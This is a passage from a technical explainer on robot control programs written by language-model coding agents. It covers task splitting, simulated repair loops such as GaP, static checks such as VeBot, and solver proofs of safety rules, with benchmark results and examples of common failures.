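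ModuLoop splits the job into subtasks, writes a block of code for each and joins the blocks. If the program crashes, the model lists possible causes and inserts print statements to tell them apart. In one case the program called a function that the installed version of an image library didn't have. The print statements showed the library's version and contents, and the model switched to the older function name. If a program runs but is inaccurate, the model looks for improvements, such as aligning the depth image with the color image. It stops after ten attempts.

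Yoon and colleagues ran each method 30 times. Splitting the job without debugging produced a working program in 23% of runs and an accurate one in 7%. Debugging without probes raised these figures to 73% and 60%, and adding probes raised them to 97% and 87%. When GPT-4o wrote the whole program at once, only 10% of its programs ran, even after debugging with probes. Current models probably need less of this help, since many coding agents already plan, print and revise on their own.

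For pick-and-place tasks, repeated test runs on the real arm risked collisions, so the model only reviewed its code against a checklist. On the easiest of five tasks, success rose from 60% with a single program to 88% with splitting and 96% with the checklist. On the hardest, putting a red block next to a blue one, success rose from 24% to 48% and then 60%.

### What newer models score

The models in CaP-X date from around the turn of 2026, and much stronger ones have come out since. Nobody seems to have published results for the seven core tasks with the strongest of these. In the closest work, *CaAP*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran CaP-Agent0 with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, one of the weaker current models, and compared it with their own system. CaAP lets a program return control to the model when an assumption fails, for example when the program can't confirm a grasp. The model then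 writes the next piece of code, starting from the current positions of the arm and objects.

| | CaP-Agent0, three 2025 models | CaP-Agent0, DeepSeek | CaAP, DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rearrange a stack | 89% | 44% | 96% |
| Insert a peg | 0% | 0% | 24% |
| Lift with two arms | 74% | 0% | 16% |
| Pass between arms | 20% | 0% | 28% |
| Average of all seven | 68% | 45% | 66% |

CaAP nearly matched the older average while querying the model once per turn instead of nine times, so the system around a model can matter as much as the model itself.

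The results are similar on LIBERO-PRO, a simulated benchmark that moves familiar objects or changes the instructions. CaP-Agent0 originally succeeded in 18% of its trials. *WorldSketch* (Wang, 2026) reran it with the much newer GPT-6.1 Sol, and it succeeded in 15%. Better code can't help much if the functions it calls fail. In the original runs, the segmentation network often marked a can of tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup the program specified, and the arm knocked over other objects because nothing planned a path around them.

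Newer models improve much more with practice. According to Huang and colleagues, ASPIRE, a system that repeatedly runs and repairs its programs, reached 62% on LIBERO-PRO with Claude Opus 4.6 and 99% with Opus 5.5. It needed roughly 200 trial runs per task with the older model and 176 with the newer one. Practice also helps on real robots. The programs in *ACE-CaP-0* (2026), also developed through repeated experience, succeeded in 221 of 240 trials across eight tasks. Packing bread was among the harder tasks, with 25 successes in 30 trials.

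In Wang and colleagues' *Embodied First Exam*, GPT-6 Astra solved 34% of 456 difficult tasks when it had only the robot's sensors and usually no resets. On the 391 tasks it could also attempt with full access to the simulator and unlimited resets, it solved 77% with that help and 30% with sensors alone. The agents could also control the robot directly or train a policy, so these figures don't measure program writing alone.

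### One program for every version of a task

A program written for one kitchen may not work in another. *Coding Agents for Generalized Task and Motion Planning Problems* (Merler, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents could write a single program that handles every version of a task, with different numbers and positions of objects. The tests used 28 simulated environments, with tasks such as retrieving a blocked object or packing parts onto a small rack. The agent had a description of the task, a simulator to experiment in and $20 of model use, but it couldn't read the simulator's source code. The finished program then had to solve 100 new versions of the task without further changes or help from a model.

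Each agent wrote five programs per environment. Sixteen of the environments came with a conventional planner, for which engineers had written the actions, conditions and motion routines by hand.

| | 16 environments with a planner | All 28 |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional planner | 47% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 56% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | 82% | 74% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 95% | 86% |

The programs also needed less computing time than the planners in environments with varying numbers of objects. Opus 5's programs took 2.1 seconds per case and GPT-6 Astra's took 0.5 seconds, compared with 29 seconds for the planners. The planners had to search for a new solution each time, while the agents had already worked out what the cases had in common.

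Much of the difference in performance came from letting the model run its own experiments. In a shelving task, the simulator reported where objects were but not where the robot's hand was. Opus 5 had the robot hold a cube, moved the arm and used the cube's position to correct its model of the arm, which cut the typical error from 38.9 to 1.8 millimeters. Another method that used Opus 5 with the same budget did far worse, averaging 28% over the 28 environments. It could read the source code, but it got only fixed feedback on each program and couldn't run its own tests.

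These tasks are easier than work in a real kitchen in one important way, because the program always has the exact position of every object. Merler and colleagues say that their results don't show how such programs would handle uncertain perception. Results also varied between runs. In the shelving task, the five programs Opus 5 wrote had success rates from 0% to 100%, and the worst one never identified which shelf to use, so one good program is weak evidence that the same model's next one will work.

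### Where generated programs go wrong

Researchers sort the failures in different ways, but five kinds of error come up repeatedly. They differ in how easy they are to notice.

| Error | In the bread task | What the software reports |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong use of a function | The program calls `find_bread()`, which doesn't exist | An error message |
| Wrong frame or unit | It treats a position relative to the camera as a position in the room | Often nothing |
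| Perception | It marks the cutting board as bread | Nothing |
| Grasp | The gripper closes on the wrapper, and the loaf slips out | Nothing, unless the program checks |
| Missing recovery | The arm carries an empty gripper to the table | Often success |

Models invent functions, variables and inputs, as well as the names of skills and objects. In *Efficient Skill Grounding via Code Refactoring with Small Language Models* (2026), one program passed an "approach distance" to a picking function that had no such input. These errors are the easiest to fix because the program stops and the error message usually names the cause, although the arm may already have moved.

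**Frames and units.** A frame is the reference point and directions used to measure a position. A program that mixes up frames or units may still run without crashing, because the wrong position is still three numbers. If the depth image were in millimeters and the program expected meters, the earlier calculation would place the loaf 200 meters to the right. A check could catch an error that large, but not one of 10 centimeters. *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents* (2026) found reversed conversions or mixed rotation formats in 47% to 82% of the geometric calculations that earlier Qwen models ran. Newer models made these errors less often.

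Some errors come from the software supplied to the model. According to its description, `plan_grasp` in CaP-X doesn't correct for the length of the gripper and leaves any correction to the program, but its code moves every grasp forward by 12 centimeters. A model that follows the description and adds its own correction would aim too deep, perhaps into the shelf. *Contact Harness* (2026) reports a similar mismatch. The tool length supplied with CaP-X was longer than the tool in the simulation, so the software had to measure the tool at the start of each run.

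**Perception.** A program can carry out every step correctly but on the wrong object. The coding agent in *Generalizing Manipulation Skills with a Local Coding Agent* (2026) mistook a rectangular hole for a square one and pushed a cube at it with increasing force until the arm triggered a protective stop. In the puzzles of *RoboARC* (2026), agents located parts to within millimeters but misjudged how far the parts extended. *Embodied Turing Machines* (2026) lists size filters with fixed thresholds among its typical design faults. A program with such a filter might ignore an unusually long baguette.

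Grasping an object is often harder than finding it. When *MobiAgent* (2026) tested CaP-X on a mobile robot, the robot reached its targets reliably but had trouble picking them up. A grasp can fail because it is poorly chosen, the arm bumps the object on the way in, or the gripper closes too early or too far. The program therefore needs to check whether the grasp succeeded, for example by measuring the gap between the fingers or the height of the object after the lift.

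**Missing recovery.** Many programs assume that each command worked. *OpenRUA* (2026), which examined 413 failed runs of Claude Opus 5, describes a program that released an object before the arm had arrived. In *A Controlled Study of Models, Skills, Feedback, and Curriculum in Agentic Robotics* (2026), 49% of all failures happened at placement, and in 93% of those, the program finished without an error although the object was in the wrong place. Checking only the error messages would therefore miss at least 45% of all failures.

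A program can also correctly implement the wrong goal. In a sorting task, Merler and colleagues' agents had to find out by experiment which bin each cube belonged in. GPT-6 Astra's programs assigned the bins by the cubes' order in the simulator's list. This worked with four cubes and failed every time with twenty. When the agent could read the simulator's source code, it found the real rule, and average success rose from 43% to 95%. *OpenRUA* attributes 58% of its failures to causes such as success criteria missing from the instruction and undocumented machine behavior. A detailed plan could prevent some of these failures, for instance by stating where on the table the bread should go.

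Adding a check after every step helps only if the check is reliable. In one of Huang and colleagues' runs, the robot had lifted the bread, but the segmentation network couldn't find it in the gripper, so the program recorded a failure. CaAP handed control back to the model, which confirmed the grasp in another way and finished the task. A simpler program might have opened the gripper to try again and dropped the bread.

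## Testing and repairing programs in simulation

In a simulated kitchen, a robot control program can drop a loaf of bread a hundred times without anyone having to pick it up. Software can move the loaf between attempts, run many attempts at once, and record where each object was when an attempt failed. Coding agents can use these records to repair the program before it runs on a real robot arm.

Graph-as-Policy (*GaP*), which Chen, Xie and colleagues at UC Berkeley, NVIDIA and Bosch published in July 2026, works this way. They designed it for jobs that a robot repeats with variations, such as packing groceries of different shapes. They assume that the robot, its cameras and its workspace stay the same, and that engineers have a 3D model of every object and know the range of starting positions. A warehouse may meet these conditions, but a home where someone buys a different loaf every week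 probably doesn't.

### How GaP builds a program

GaP's programs are computation graphs. An agent called the orchestrator splits the task into segments and decides what follows when each one succeeds or fails. Other agents then write a subgraph for each segment, and the orchestrator joins them. Chen and colleagues published a sample for moving an object to a target location. Applied to the bread, its top level would be:

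| Segment | If it succeeds | If it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Find the bread | Find the table | Abort |
| Find the table | Grasp the bread | Abort |
| Grasp the bread | Carry and release | Abort |
| Carry and release | Done | Abort |

"Abort" opens the gripper and sends the arm to its home position, which is harmless if the robot hasn't found the bread. But if something blocks the arm on the way to the table, the robot drops the loaf wherever the arm is. A reviewer has a fair chance of noticing this problem in a graph with four segments.

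Below that level, "Find the bread" has three nodes. The first fetches the camera images, the second works out which 3D points belong to the bread, and the third fits a box around those points. The nodes draw on a library of 51 skills: 15 for perception, 15 for processing images and 3D points, 8 for motion planning, 5 for planning grasps, and 8 for verification and control. Many of these skills are primitives, such as solving for joint angles. Each skill declares its inputs and outputs, much like an entry in a skill contract.

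Agents can also write short Python scripts for jobs that no skill covers, such as converting between data formats. Their instructions tell them not to rewrite the scripts that come with a skill. Rewriting them is "the leading cause of correctness regressions in this pipeline", because the new versions import the wrong modules, simplify the mathematics or drop parameters.

Before anything runs, software checks how the graph is connected. Every node must be reachable from the start, every segment must specify what happens after it succeeds, and every input must come from an earlier output of the same type. The checks would reject a graph that feeds a set of pixels to a node that requires a box. They would probably accept a subgraph that uses the wrong box, such as the table's instead of the bread's, because both have the same type.

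An interpreter on the robot's computer runs the finished graph without an agent. Some perception skills still use a vision-language model to choose the right object from several candidates, so the robot can pick up the wrong one even though the graph is fixed.

### The repair loop

A new graph often fails in some of the situations it has to handle. GaP repairs it as follows:

1. Software draws a set of task instances, each with different starting positions.
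2. It runs the graph on all of them in parallel.
3. It compares the objects' positions and contacts before and after each segment and tests the segment's postcondition. This locates the failure.
4. An agent edits the graph. It may change a node's inputs (such as the words that describe an object to the detector), rewire nodes, rewrite a short script, or swap one skill for another.
5. The edited graph goes through the wiring checks and then runs on 100 fresh instances. If the success rate falls or the task takes longer, the system rejects the edit.
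6. The loop repeats until performance levels off.

GaP scores each graph with this formula:

*J* = *w*ₛ · 1(success) + *w*ₜ · Φ

The term 1(success) equals 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails. Φ is the throughput, meaning the success rate divided by the time per task, and *w*ₛ and *w*ₜ are weights. The best graph *G*\* has the highest average score over starting situations *x* drawn from the allowed range *B*:

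*G*\* = argmax over *G* of E[*J*], with *x* drawn from *B*

On its own, this formula can favor a faster but less reliable graph. Suppose one graph succeeds 97% of the time and takes 60 seconds, and another succeeds 94% of the time and takes 30. They complete about 58 and 113 tasks an hour. With *w*ₛ = 1 and *w*ₜ = 0.01, the first scores 0.97 + 0.58 = 1.55 and the second 0.94 + 1.13 = 2.07, although the second fails twice as often. The test in step 5 prevents this by rejecting any edit that lowers the success rate.

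However, 100 instances are too few to detect small losses. If the current graph failed 3 times in 100, an edited graph with a true failure rate of 5% would still fail 3 times or fewer in about a quarter of such tests. In a long series of edits, some harmful ones could therefore pass.

The postconditions work only in simulation. A separate agent writes them using exact data from the simulator, such as whether the loaf is touching the gripper, which is not available in a real kitchen. The agent is not allowed to use camera data, because a check that relies on the camera could repeat the camera's errors. GaP has a setting for enforcing postconditions during real runs, but its documentation calls it "currently a no-op", meaning that it does nothing. A check that caught an empty gripper in every simulated run may therefore be missing when the real arm fails to grasp the loaf, unless one of the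 nodes has its own check.

*Act-Observe-Rewrite* (Kumar, 2026) gives the repairing agent more freedom than GaP does. Between trials, a single agent looks at images and the outcome of the last trial, then writes an entirely new Python controller. This allows repairs that GaP's four kinds of edit can't make, but a reviewer would have to read a whole new program each time, whereas a change in GaP can be as small as a different skill in one node. GaP's loop has no step where a person approves the change, although it would be easy to add one.

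### Making popcorn

The popcorn task shows what the loop can fix. The robot has to turn on a stove, pick up a pan of popcorn, put it on the burner, wait, and turn the stove off. GaP's first graph, which reused grasping skills from its grocery tasks, could turn the knob but often failed to pick up or place the pan. It succeeded 33% of the time.

Chen and colleagues published the feedback from a first round of 30 simulated runs. The nodes that locate the pan and the burner passed in all 30, and the grasp passed in 25. In one failed run, the gripper went from fully open to fully closed while the pan stayed at the same height, touching only the table. Placement failed when the arm released the pan too far from the burner, since the pan had to cover at least 70% of the burner to pass.

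Three changes made most of the difference:

| Iterations | Problem | Edit |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | The gripper often missed the pan | Swap the grasp skill, which used one neural network, for one that also tries grasps calculated from a box around the object |
| 4 | The gripper should hold the pan by its handle | Change the detector's prompt so that it looks for the handle |
| 4–8 | With the new grasp, the pan no longer lined up with the burner | Adjust the offset used for placing it |

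The repaired graph succeeded 94% of the time in simulation. Each iteration took about 15 minutes, nearly all of it spent running the simulator. The second edit changed a perception node, even though perception had passed every check in the first round, so the segment where a failure appears isn't always the one that needs repair.

None of these edits changed the order of the steps. The plan "turn on the stove, pick up the pan, put it on the burner" describes both the graph that worked a third of the time and the one that worked 94% of the time equally well, so someone who approved that plan would have had no way to tell them apart.

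On a real arm, the repaired graph made popcorn in 18 of 20 trials. One failure came from an error in solving for joint angles during a straight-line movement. In the other, small errors in the arm's position added up until the gripper missed. With only 20 trials, the true success rate could plausibly be from about 68% to 99%.

### Fetching and packing groceries

GaP's first graphs for the grocery tasks worked well enough that Chen and colleagues didn't use the loop to improve the success rate. The robot had to find a named item and put it in a basket, or pack six items in any order. Two of the competing systems, π0.5 and MolmoAct2, are VLAs fine-tuned on the benchmark's original layout. TiPToP is a task and motion planner that uses a vision-language model to identify objects. The table shows success rates in simulation or, for packing, the share of items that ended up in the container. Each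 figure is based on 100 instances.

| | Original layout | Objects moved within a 20 cm square | Item and basket swapped | All changes combined | Pack six items, varied positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96% | 78% | 15% | 20% | 18% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97% | 90% | 26% | 20% | 18% |
| TiPToP | 22% | 29% | 24% | 24% | 46% |
| CaP-X | – | 7% | 5% | 10% | 1% |
| GaP | 95% | 95% | 97% | 97% | 98% |

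The VLAs matched GaP on the layout they were trained on but did much worse once the basket moved. GaP locates the basket on each run, so moving it has little effect. The two approaches can also be combined. When a GaP graph first moved the arm's camera above the item and then handed control to MolmoAct2, success with all the changes rose from 20% to 66%. On the original layout, success fell from 97% to 70%, perhaps because the new starting position was less common in the VLA's training data.

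Most of TiPToP's failures occurred because its planners couldn't find a workable motion. GaP's lead over TiPToP comes partly from better skills. When Chen and colleagues gave TiPToP the perception and grasping skills from GaP's library, its success rate rose from 24% to 53% at fetching an item and from 34% to 60% at packing. With real groceries, GaP fetched the right item in 25 of 25 trials and packed 28 of 30 items, while TiPToP fetched the right item in 8 of 25 trials and packed 10 of 30 items.

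The CaP-X row is much less informative. Its agent received only the instruction and a picture of the starting scene, whereas GaP also had the object models and a known workspace. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fair. They suggest reading the row as GaP with a single agent and no repair loop, but the missing information makes it a poor substitute for that too. The repair loop can't explain the difference between CaP-X and GaP, since GaP's grocery success rates didn't depend on it.

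### Would a stronger model need the graph?

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of GaP on the grocery tasks. When a single model wrote ordinary Python instead of a graph, success fell to zero. The high-level logic was sometimes right, but small errors in function names or data formats ended every trial. Success was also zero when a single model wrote the whole graph, because every graph failed the wiring checks before the robot could move. Error messages didn't help much, as the model tended to fix one kind of mistake and bring back another.

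These results are less decisive than they look because they all come from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, a small, cheap model. GaP builds a graph with fewer than 30 calls to it, for about one cent in total. The Python test was also unusually hard because the model had to recall the names and formats of low-level functions, which most coding agents can look up.

Other experiments make it very unlikely that free-form Python generally fails. Fu and colleagues' CaP-Agent0 and the GPT-6 Astra agent tested by Merler and colleagues both succeeded most of the time with free-form code. *Demonstration-Free Robotic Control via LLM Agents* (2026) reports that a general-purpose agent with one round of human feedback achieved an 88.2% success rate on LIBERO, the benchmark that GaP's grocery tasks come from.

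The tasks and the information available differed too much for a direct comparison with GaP, and nobody seems to have repeated its ablations with a stronger model. Most likely, the graph and the division of labor let a very cheap model do work that would otherwise need a better one. That advantage will probably shrink as models improve. A graph would still be easier to inspect than a long Python script, and for human approval that matters more than a small model's success rate.

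### What the simulator leaves out

Someone has to set the physical properties of objects, such as the bread's weight and how slippery its wrapper is, before a program can be tested in simulation. GaP's simulator takes the shapes of objects and their possible positions from the task description. Chen and colleagues neither measured properties of the real objects and machinery to copy into the simulator (system identification) nor varied such properties at random so that a program had to work across a range of them (domain randomization).

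The 100 fresh instances therefore put objects in different places but share the same assumptions about physics. If the simulated wrapper has more friction than the real one, a gentle squeeze might hold the loaf in all 100 runs but let it slip in the kitchen. Running 10,000 instances wouldn't reveal the error. O'Shei (2026) likewise complains in *Agentic simulation shifts the robotics data bottleneck* that the general approach tunes code to the simulator instead of to real friction, sensor noise and backlash (the play between a joint's gears).

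Cameras cause similar trouble. In GaP's trials of plugging in cables with a real arm, changes in lighting and shadows sometimes hid the socket from the vision system, and a simulator can include shadows only if someone thinks to add them.

The loop can also remove precautions that matter only outside the simulator. Chen and colleagues ran it again to make the programs faster, and throughput on the grocery-fetching task rose from 50 to 124 cycles an hour with no drop in the success rate. One type of edit reused an earlier perception result instead of looking again. That saves time and is safe in a simulation where nothing moves by itself. In a shop, a customer might move the basket after the robot has looked at it, and the arm would then release the groceries where the basket used to be. This failure would appear in simulation only if the task instances included such a customer.

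Even so, programs have often transferred well. GaP's popcorn graph scored 94% in simulation and 90% on the real arm. The small model that Fu and colleagues trained in simulation even stacked cubes more reliably on a real arm than in the simulator. One likely reason is that a program calls the same functions in both places, while perception networks handle much of the difference between simulated and real images. But these were mostly slow tasks with rigid objects, where weight and friction matter less than position. Chen and colleagues say that soft objects, moving targets and tasks with fast-changing forces need more work.

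### Wiping a metal rod

A Berkeley experiment from November 2026 tested whether an agent could build the simulator as well as the control program for a task involving a soft object, wiping ink off a metal rod with a sponge. *减少对海量训练数据和人工编程的依赖，AI智能体让机器人快速掌握新技能* (张, 2026) summarizes the university's November 9 account. The researchers gave OpenAI's Astra model access to simulation software and a short video of a real robot doing the task. In less than an hour, the model built a physics simulation that reproduced the video, including how the sponge deformed under pressure. It then used GaP to write a control program and improved it through repeated simulated runs. The program worked on the real robot.

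This is fast. Lorica (2026) points out in *I changed my mind about world models* that building a simulation that captures the properties that determine success usually takes a lot of labor. MIT's *AI agents create virtual playgrounds to help robots get crucial training data* describes SceneSmith, another system in which agents build simulated scenes. SceneSmith builds whole rooms with many objects, but it can take several hours per scene and doesn't yet handle soft objects such as sponges.

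In a separate attempt, according to WATTBA's *Onderzoekers testen robotcode met AI-agents in simulaties* (2026), the robot misjudged the rod's weight and knocked it over. Some simple physics shows why simulated tests can miss this. If an upright rod doesn't slide, it tips over when

*F* · *h* > *m* · *g* · *b*

where *F* is the sideways push, *h* is the height of the push, *m* is the rod's mass, *g* is 9.8 m/s², and *b* is the distance from the center of the base to its edge. Suppose the sponge presses 20 centimeters up and *b* is 2 centimeters. A simulated rod of 2 kilograms stays upright until the push reaches about 2 newtons. If the real rod weighs 1 kilogram, it tips at about 1 newton. A program that pushes with 1.5 newtons would pass every simulated test and knock over the real rod every time.

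The original video showed the rod staying upright, which sets only a minimum for its mass, because a much heavier rod would have looked the same. A video of the rod falling sets a maximum, provided the force of the push is known. The researchers gave the model the video of the failure, and it revised the simulation and the program for another attempt. Neither 张 nor WATTBA gives a success rate or says how the revised program performed, so the experiment shows that the method can work but not how often it does.

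Ambi Robotics, which Ken Goldberg of the GaP team co-founded, makes robots that sort packages. The company has already applied the method to sorting data from its working robots and tested new settings for them. WATTBA reports that each updated robot sorts over 15,000 more packages a year, or about 41 a day, and that the update runs on 30% of the company's robots in the United States.

Agents can also practice on real robots instead of in a simulator. With *ENPIRE*, a system from NVIDIA, coding agents developed control policies on real robots that reached 99% success at tasks such as sorting pins into a box and cutting a zip tie. Testing this way includes real friction and weight, but failures also have real consequences. Knocking over a metal rod does little harm, but handling a pan of hot oil would require much more certainty before the first attempt.

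## Checking the program before it runs

A simulated run shows what a program does in the situations someone thought to try. Software can also check a program's code without running it and reject the program before any motor moves. Most of these checks take well under a second, so a coding agent can repeat them after every edit, but they differ a lot in what they can establish.

| Check | What it establishes | An error it catches in the bread task | An error it misses |
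|---|---|---|---|
| Parsing | The text is a valid program | A missing bracket | A misspelled object name |
| Types and ranges | Each value is of the right kind and within its limits | A lift of 2 meters | A permitted lift that hits a low shelf |
| Order of calls | Required calls come first | Driving before the robot has started its mapping software | A wrong order that no rule forbids |
| Reachability | The current map shows a free route | Driving to the fridge when a chair blocks the way | A chair that someone moves a minute later |
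| Proof | A stated rule holds for every input in a stated range | A speed that is too high only when the fridge is far away | Anything the rule leaves out |

The checks in the upper rows screen programs roughly as the validation gate screens plans. Even these are hard to apply to Python, because a variable can hold a number on one line and text on the next. *An Empirical Analysis of Static Analysis Methods* (2026) tested tools including the type checkers Mypy and Pyright on code from six language models. The tools found at most 70% of the bugs, and there were some kinds of error that no such tool could find. It may be easier to have the model write in a smaller language than to check its Python.

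### VeBot

Nie, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *An Environment-Aware Verification Framework for LLM-Generated Robot Control Programs*, took this approach with a system called VeBot. The model writes in a restricted Robot Control Language (RCL), in which each command stands for a complete robot ability. For example, `forward 3;` drives ahead, `goto 0,0,90;` drives to a position and turns to a heading, and `grasp "bottle";` picks up a bottle. Assignments, "if" and "while" work as in Python. RCL hides raw sensor data and motor commands, so the model can't make mistakes with them, but it also can't program a new way to grip an object.

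The prompt contains the task, the grammar with examples, and a short description of the surroundings. Three analyses then examine the program:

- **Lexical analysis** splits the text into units such as keywords, names and numbers. It rejects `123.23.45` because no number has two decimal points.
- **Syntactic analysis** checks that these units form valid commands and arranges them in a tree. It rejects `forward 10, 5;` because `forward` takes one number.
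- **Semantic analysis** goes through the tree in program order. Every variable needs a value before its first use, every input needs the right type and range, and some commands need others before them. For instance, `goto` is valid only after `slam`, which starts the software that maps the surroundings and tracks the robot's position.

If the program fails the check, the model receives the line number, the faulty text and the cause. The analysis skips past each error and continues, so it can report several at once. A program that passes becomes a control-flow graph, in which nodes are blocks of commands and edges show which blocks can run next. An "if" statement has two edges leading out of it.

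The next check compares the program with the robot's map, which is incomplete at the start. VeBot therefore verifies one segment at a time. It follows the graph from the entry and tests each command against the map and the latest observations. `forward 3` needs three meters of free space, and `grasp` needs an object within reach and a gripper position that the arm can achieve. There are three possible results:

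- If the command passes, VeBot adds it to the verified segment and predicts its effect on the robot's position.
- If the destination is in an area the robot hasn't observed, VeBot can't judge the command yet. It runs the verified segment and sends the robot to the nearest reachable point on the known map. The sensors fill in more of the map, and checking resumes.
- If the command would cause a collision or the robot can't reach the destination, VeBot reports the error to the model, which rewrites that part of the program.

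VeBot also pauses at an "if" when the answer depends on something the robot hasn't seen. Nie and colleagues illustrate the process with a request to fetch a television remote from a table:

| Stage | What VeBot finds | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Syntactic analysis | `goto 1,4` has no heading | The model changes it to `goto 1,4,90` |
| First segment | `slam` passes, but the point (1, 4) is in an unobserved area | The robot starts mapping and drives as close as it can |
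| Second segment | The following "if" depends on whether the camera detects a remote | The robot looks at the table |
| Third segment | `grasp "remote"` passes, but the robot can't reach (3, 2), its next destination | The model has to rewrite the ending |

By the time VeBot finds the last error, the robot has crossed the room and may be holding the remote. This is hard to avoid when there is no map in advance, but it means VeBot can't verify at the start that the whole program is feasible.

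Nie and colleagues tested 35 simulated tasks, from grasping a cube to responding to "I am thirsty". VeBot succeeded on more than 88% of them with each of five language models. The three competing methods stayed below 60%. One was Code as Policies with a single attempt, another returned Python's error messages to the model, and the third, ProgPrompt, also had the model write its own checks into the program. The results were similar on 15 tasks with a real robot in one room:

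| Model | Code as Policies | With error messages | ProgPrompt | VeBot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-8B | 20% | 33% | 33% | 80% |
| Qwen-32B | 33% | 40% | 53% | 87% |
| GPT-4o | 40% | 47% | 53% | 93% |

"Success" here means that the code ran without program errors or runtime failures, so a robot that responds to "I am thirsty" by delivering an empty cup counts as a success. Every method except plain Code as Policies was allowed up to five repairs. The experiment changed the language, the checks and the error messages together, so it doesn't show which of them helped most. Current models make fewer of these mistakes and would probably gain less.

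VeBot doesn't yet recheck a segment when something changes unexpectedly. If someone pushes a chair into the route after the check, only limits enforced during motion can prevent a collision.

### Asking a solver for a counterexample

A constraint solver can cover infinitely many states of the world, while a map check considers only one. Given a set of conditions, the solver either finds values that satisfy all of them or shows that none exist. SafeGate uses a solver to check plans, and the same technique works on program code.

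Suppose a model writes this rule to slow a mobile robot near obstacles:

*v* = 0.05 + 0.2*d*

The rule sets the robot's speed *v*, in meters per second, based on *d*, the distance to the nearest obstacle, which ranges from 0 to 1.5 meters. The robot must never exceed 0.25 m/s. An engineer who tests the rule at 0, 0.5 and 1 meter gets speeds of 0.05, 0.15 and 0.25 m/s, all acceptable.

To use a solver, the engineer asks for a violation: is there any *d* between 0 and 1.5 for which 0.05 + 0.2*d* > 0.25? Subtracting 0.05 and dividing by 0.2 gives *d* > 1, so the solver returns a value above 1 meter, such as 1.25, where the speed is 0.30. A cap fixes the rule:

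*v* = min(0.25, 0.05 + 0.2*d*)

The engineer then repeats the question. The smaller of two numbers can't exceed 0.25 when one of them is 0.25, so the solver reports that no such *d* exists. That answer is a proof for every distance in the range. With Z3, a widely used solver, both questions fit in a few lines:

```python
from z3 import Real, Solver, If

d = Real("d")
rule = 0.05 + 0.2 * d
capped = If(rule > 0.25, 0.25, rule)

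for v in (rule, capped):
    s = Solver()
    s.add(d >= 0, d <= 1.5, v > 0.25)
    print(s.check())   # first "sat" (violation found), then "unsat"
```

The proof assumes the sensor's reading stays between 0 and 1.5. Some sensors return −1 to signal a fault, and the capped rule would turn that into −0.15 m/s, so the robot would drive backwards. The proof also covers only the commanded speed. If the motor overshoots by 10%, the robot moves at 0.275 m/s and exceeds the limit.

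The rule itself has a worse problem. It still commands 0.05 m/s at a distance of zero, so the robot can push slowly into a wall without violating the property that the solver proved.

Proving that a robot won't hit anything requires a model of its motion. *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots* (2016) gives such proofs for wheeled robots. With stationary obstacles, the robot in its basic model may accelerate only if the nearest obstacle is farther away than

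*v*²/(2*b*) + (*A*/*b* + 1)(*A*ε²/2 + ε*v*)

where *b* is the braking power the robot can rely on, *A* is its maximum acceleration and ε is the longest delay before its controller can react. The first term is the stopping distance from the current speed. The second adds the distance the robot covers during the delay, plus the extra braking distance from the speed it gains.

At 0.25 m/s, with *A* and *b* both 0.5 m/s² and a delay of 0.1 seconds, the robot needs about 12 centimeters to stop. If a wet floor halves its braking power, it needs about 21. The proof holds for any values of these quantities, but someone has to supply accurate values for the robot. Moving obstacles also require a known maximum speed, and the basic guarantee for them is weaker. It ensures that the robot has stopped before any contact, but a person can still walk into it.

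### Proofs for 174 generated programs

*From Language Models to Control Policies* (Siboni, Kiamousavi and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest test of solver proofs on generated control code. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote Python controllers for a simulated rolling mill, which flattens a hot steel slab in several passes. Before each pass, the controller chooses how much to reduce the slab's thickness, how long to wait and how fast to roll.

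Siboni and colleagues wrote 11 formal requirements and checked 174 of the controllers against them. Software translated each controller's Python into constraints for Z3, then used 207 sample inputs to test the requirements that Z3 couldn't settle. A full audit typically took 0.05 seconds.

| Type of requirement | Example | Result for that example |
|---|---|---|
| Safety (3) | Never make the slab thinner than the target | Proved for all 174 |
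| Expected direction (3) | Never roll faster because the force is higher | Proved for 45, disproved for 2, tested for 127 |
| Responsiveness (3) | Change the rolling speed with force or temperature | 92 never did in the tests |
| Consistency (2) | Don't jump to a very different output after a tiny change in input | 2 failed in the tests |

Z3 also proved that every controller met the other two safety requirements, which were to stay within the mill's limit for one pass and never to request a negative reduction. These proofs rely heavily on separate software, shared by the controllers, that calculates which reductions are permitted at each pass and blocks all others. The proofs show that any permitted reduction satisfies the requirements, so they don't mean that the model wrote unusually careful code.

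The safety requirements cover the controller's choices but not their physical effects. In 81 simulated cases, the best controller exceeded the mill's force or torque limits 13 times, while a simple hand-written one did so 4 times.

#### A wrong proof for 63 programs

One requirement was that a thicker slab should never get a smaller reduction than a thinner one. At first, the tool marked this as proved for 63 controllers, including the best one, even though that controller reduced a 7.00 mm slab by 2.0 mm and a 7.05 mm slab by only 0.7 mm.

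The fault was in the translation from Python to constraints. When the translator reached a line it couldn't handle, it kept the variable's previous value. A simplified version of the problem looks like this:

```python
reduction = 0
reduction = choose_from_permitted(options, remaining)
return reduction
```

The translator couldn't process the helper function in the second line, so it gave Z3 a controller that always returns 0. A constant never gets smaller as the slab gets thicker, so Z3 correctly proved that this substitute met the requirement, but the proof didn't apply to the original program.

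After Siboni and colleagues changed the translator to mark such values as unknown, the tool could not prove that any of the 174 controllers met this requirement. Tests then found violations in 13 of them but missed the violation in the best controller. The audit also found a mistake in the check for another requirement. The tool had compared a formula with itself, so it reported all 174 controllers as correct. The corrected check proved that 98 met the requirement.

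Running the verifier on programs known to break each requirement is a useful precaution, because if it accepts one, its other proofs are suspect too. The underlying software is also worth testing. In kirancodes.me's *who watches the watchers*, a Claude agent ran over 105 million automated tests on a compression program written and verified in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. It found no memory errors in the verified code but found one in Lean's runtime software. A robot program likewise depends on camera drivers and motion libraries that its proof doesn't cover.

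#### Safe programs that never finish

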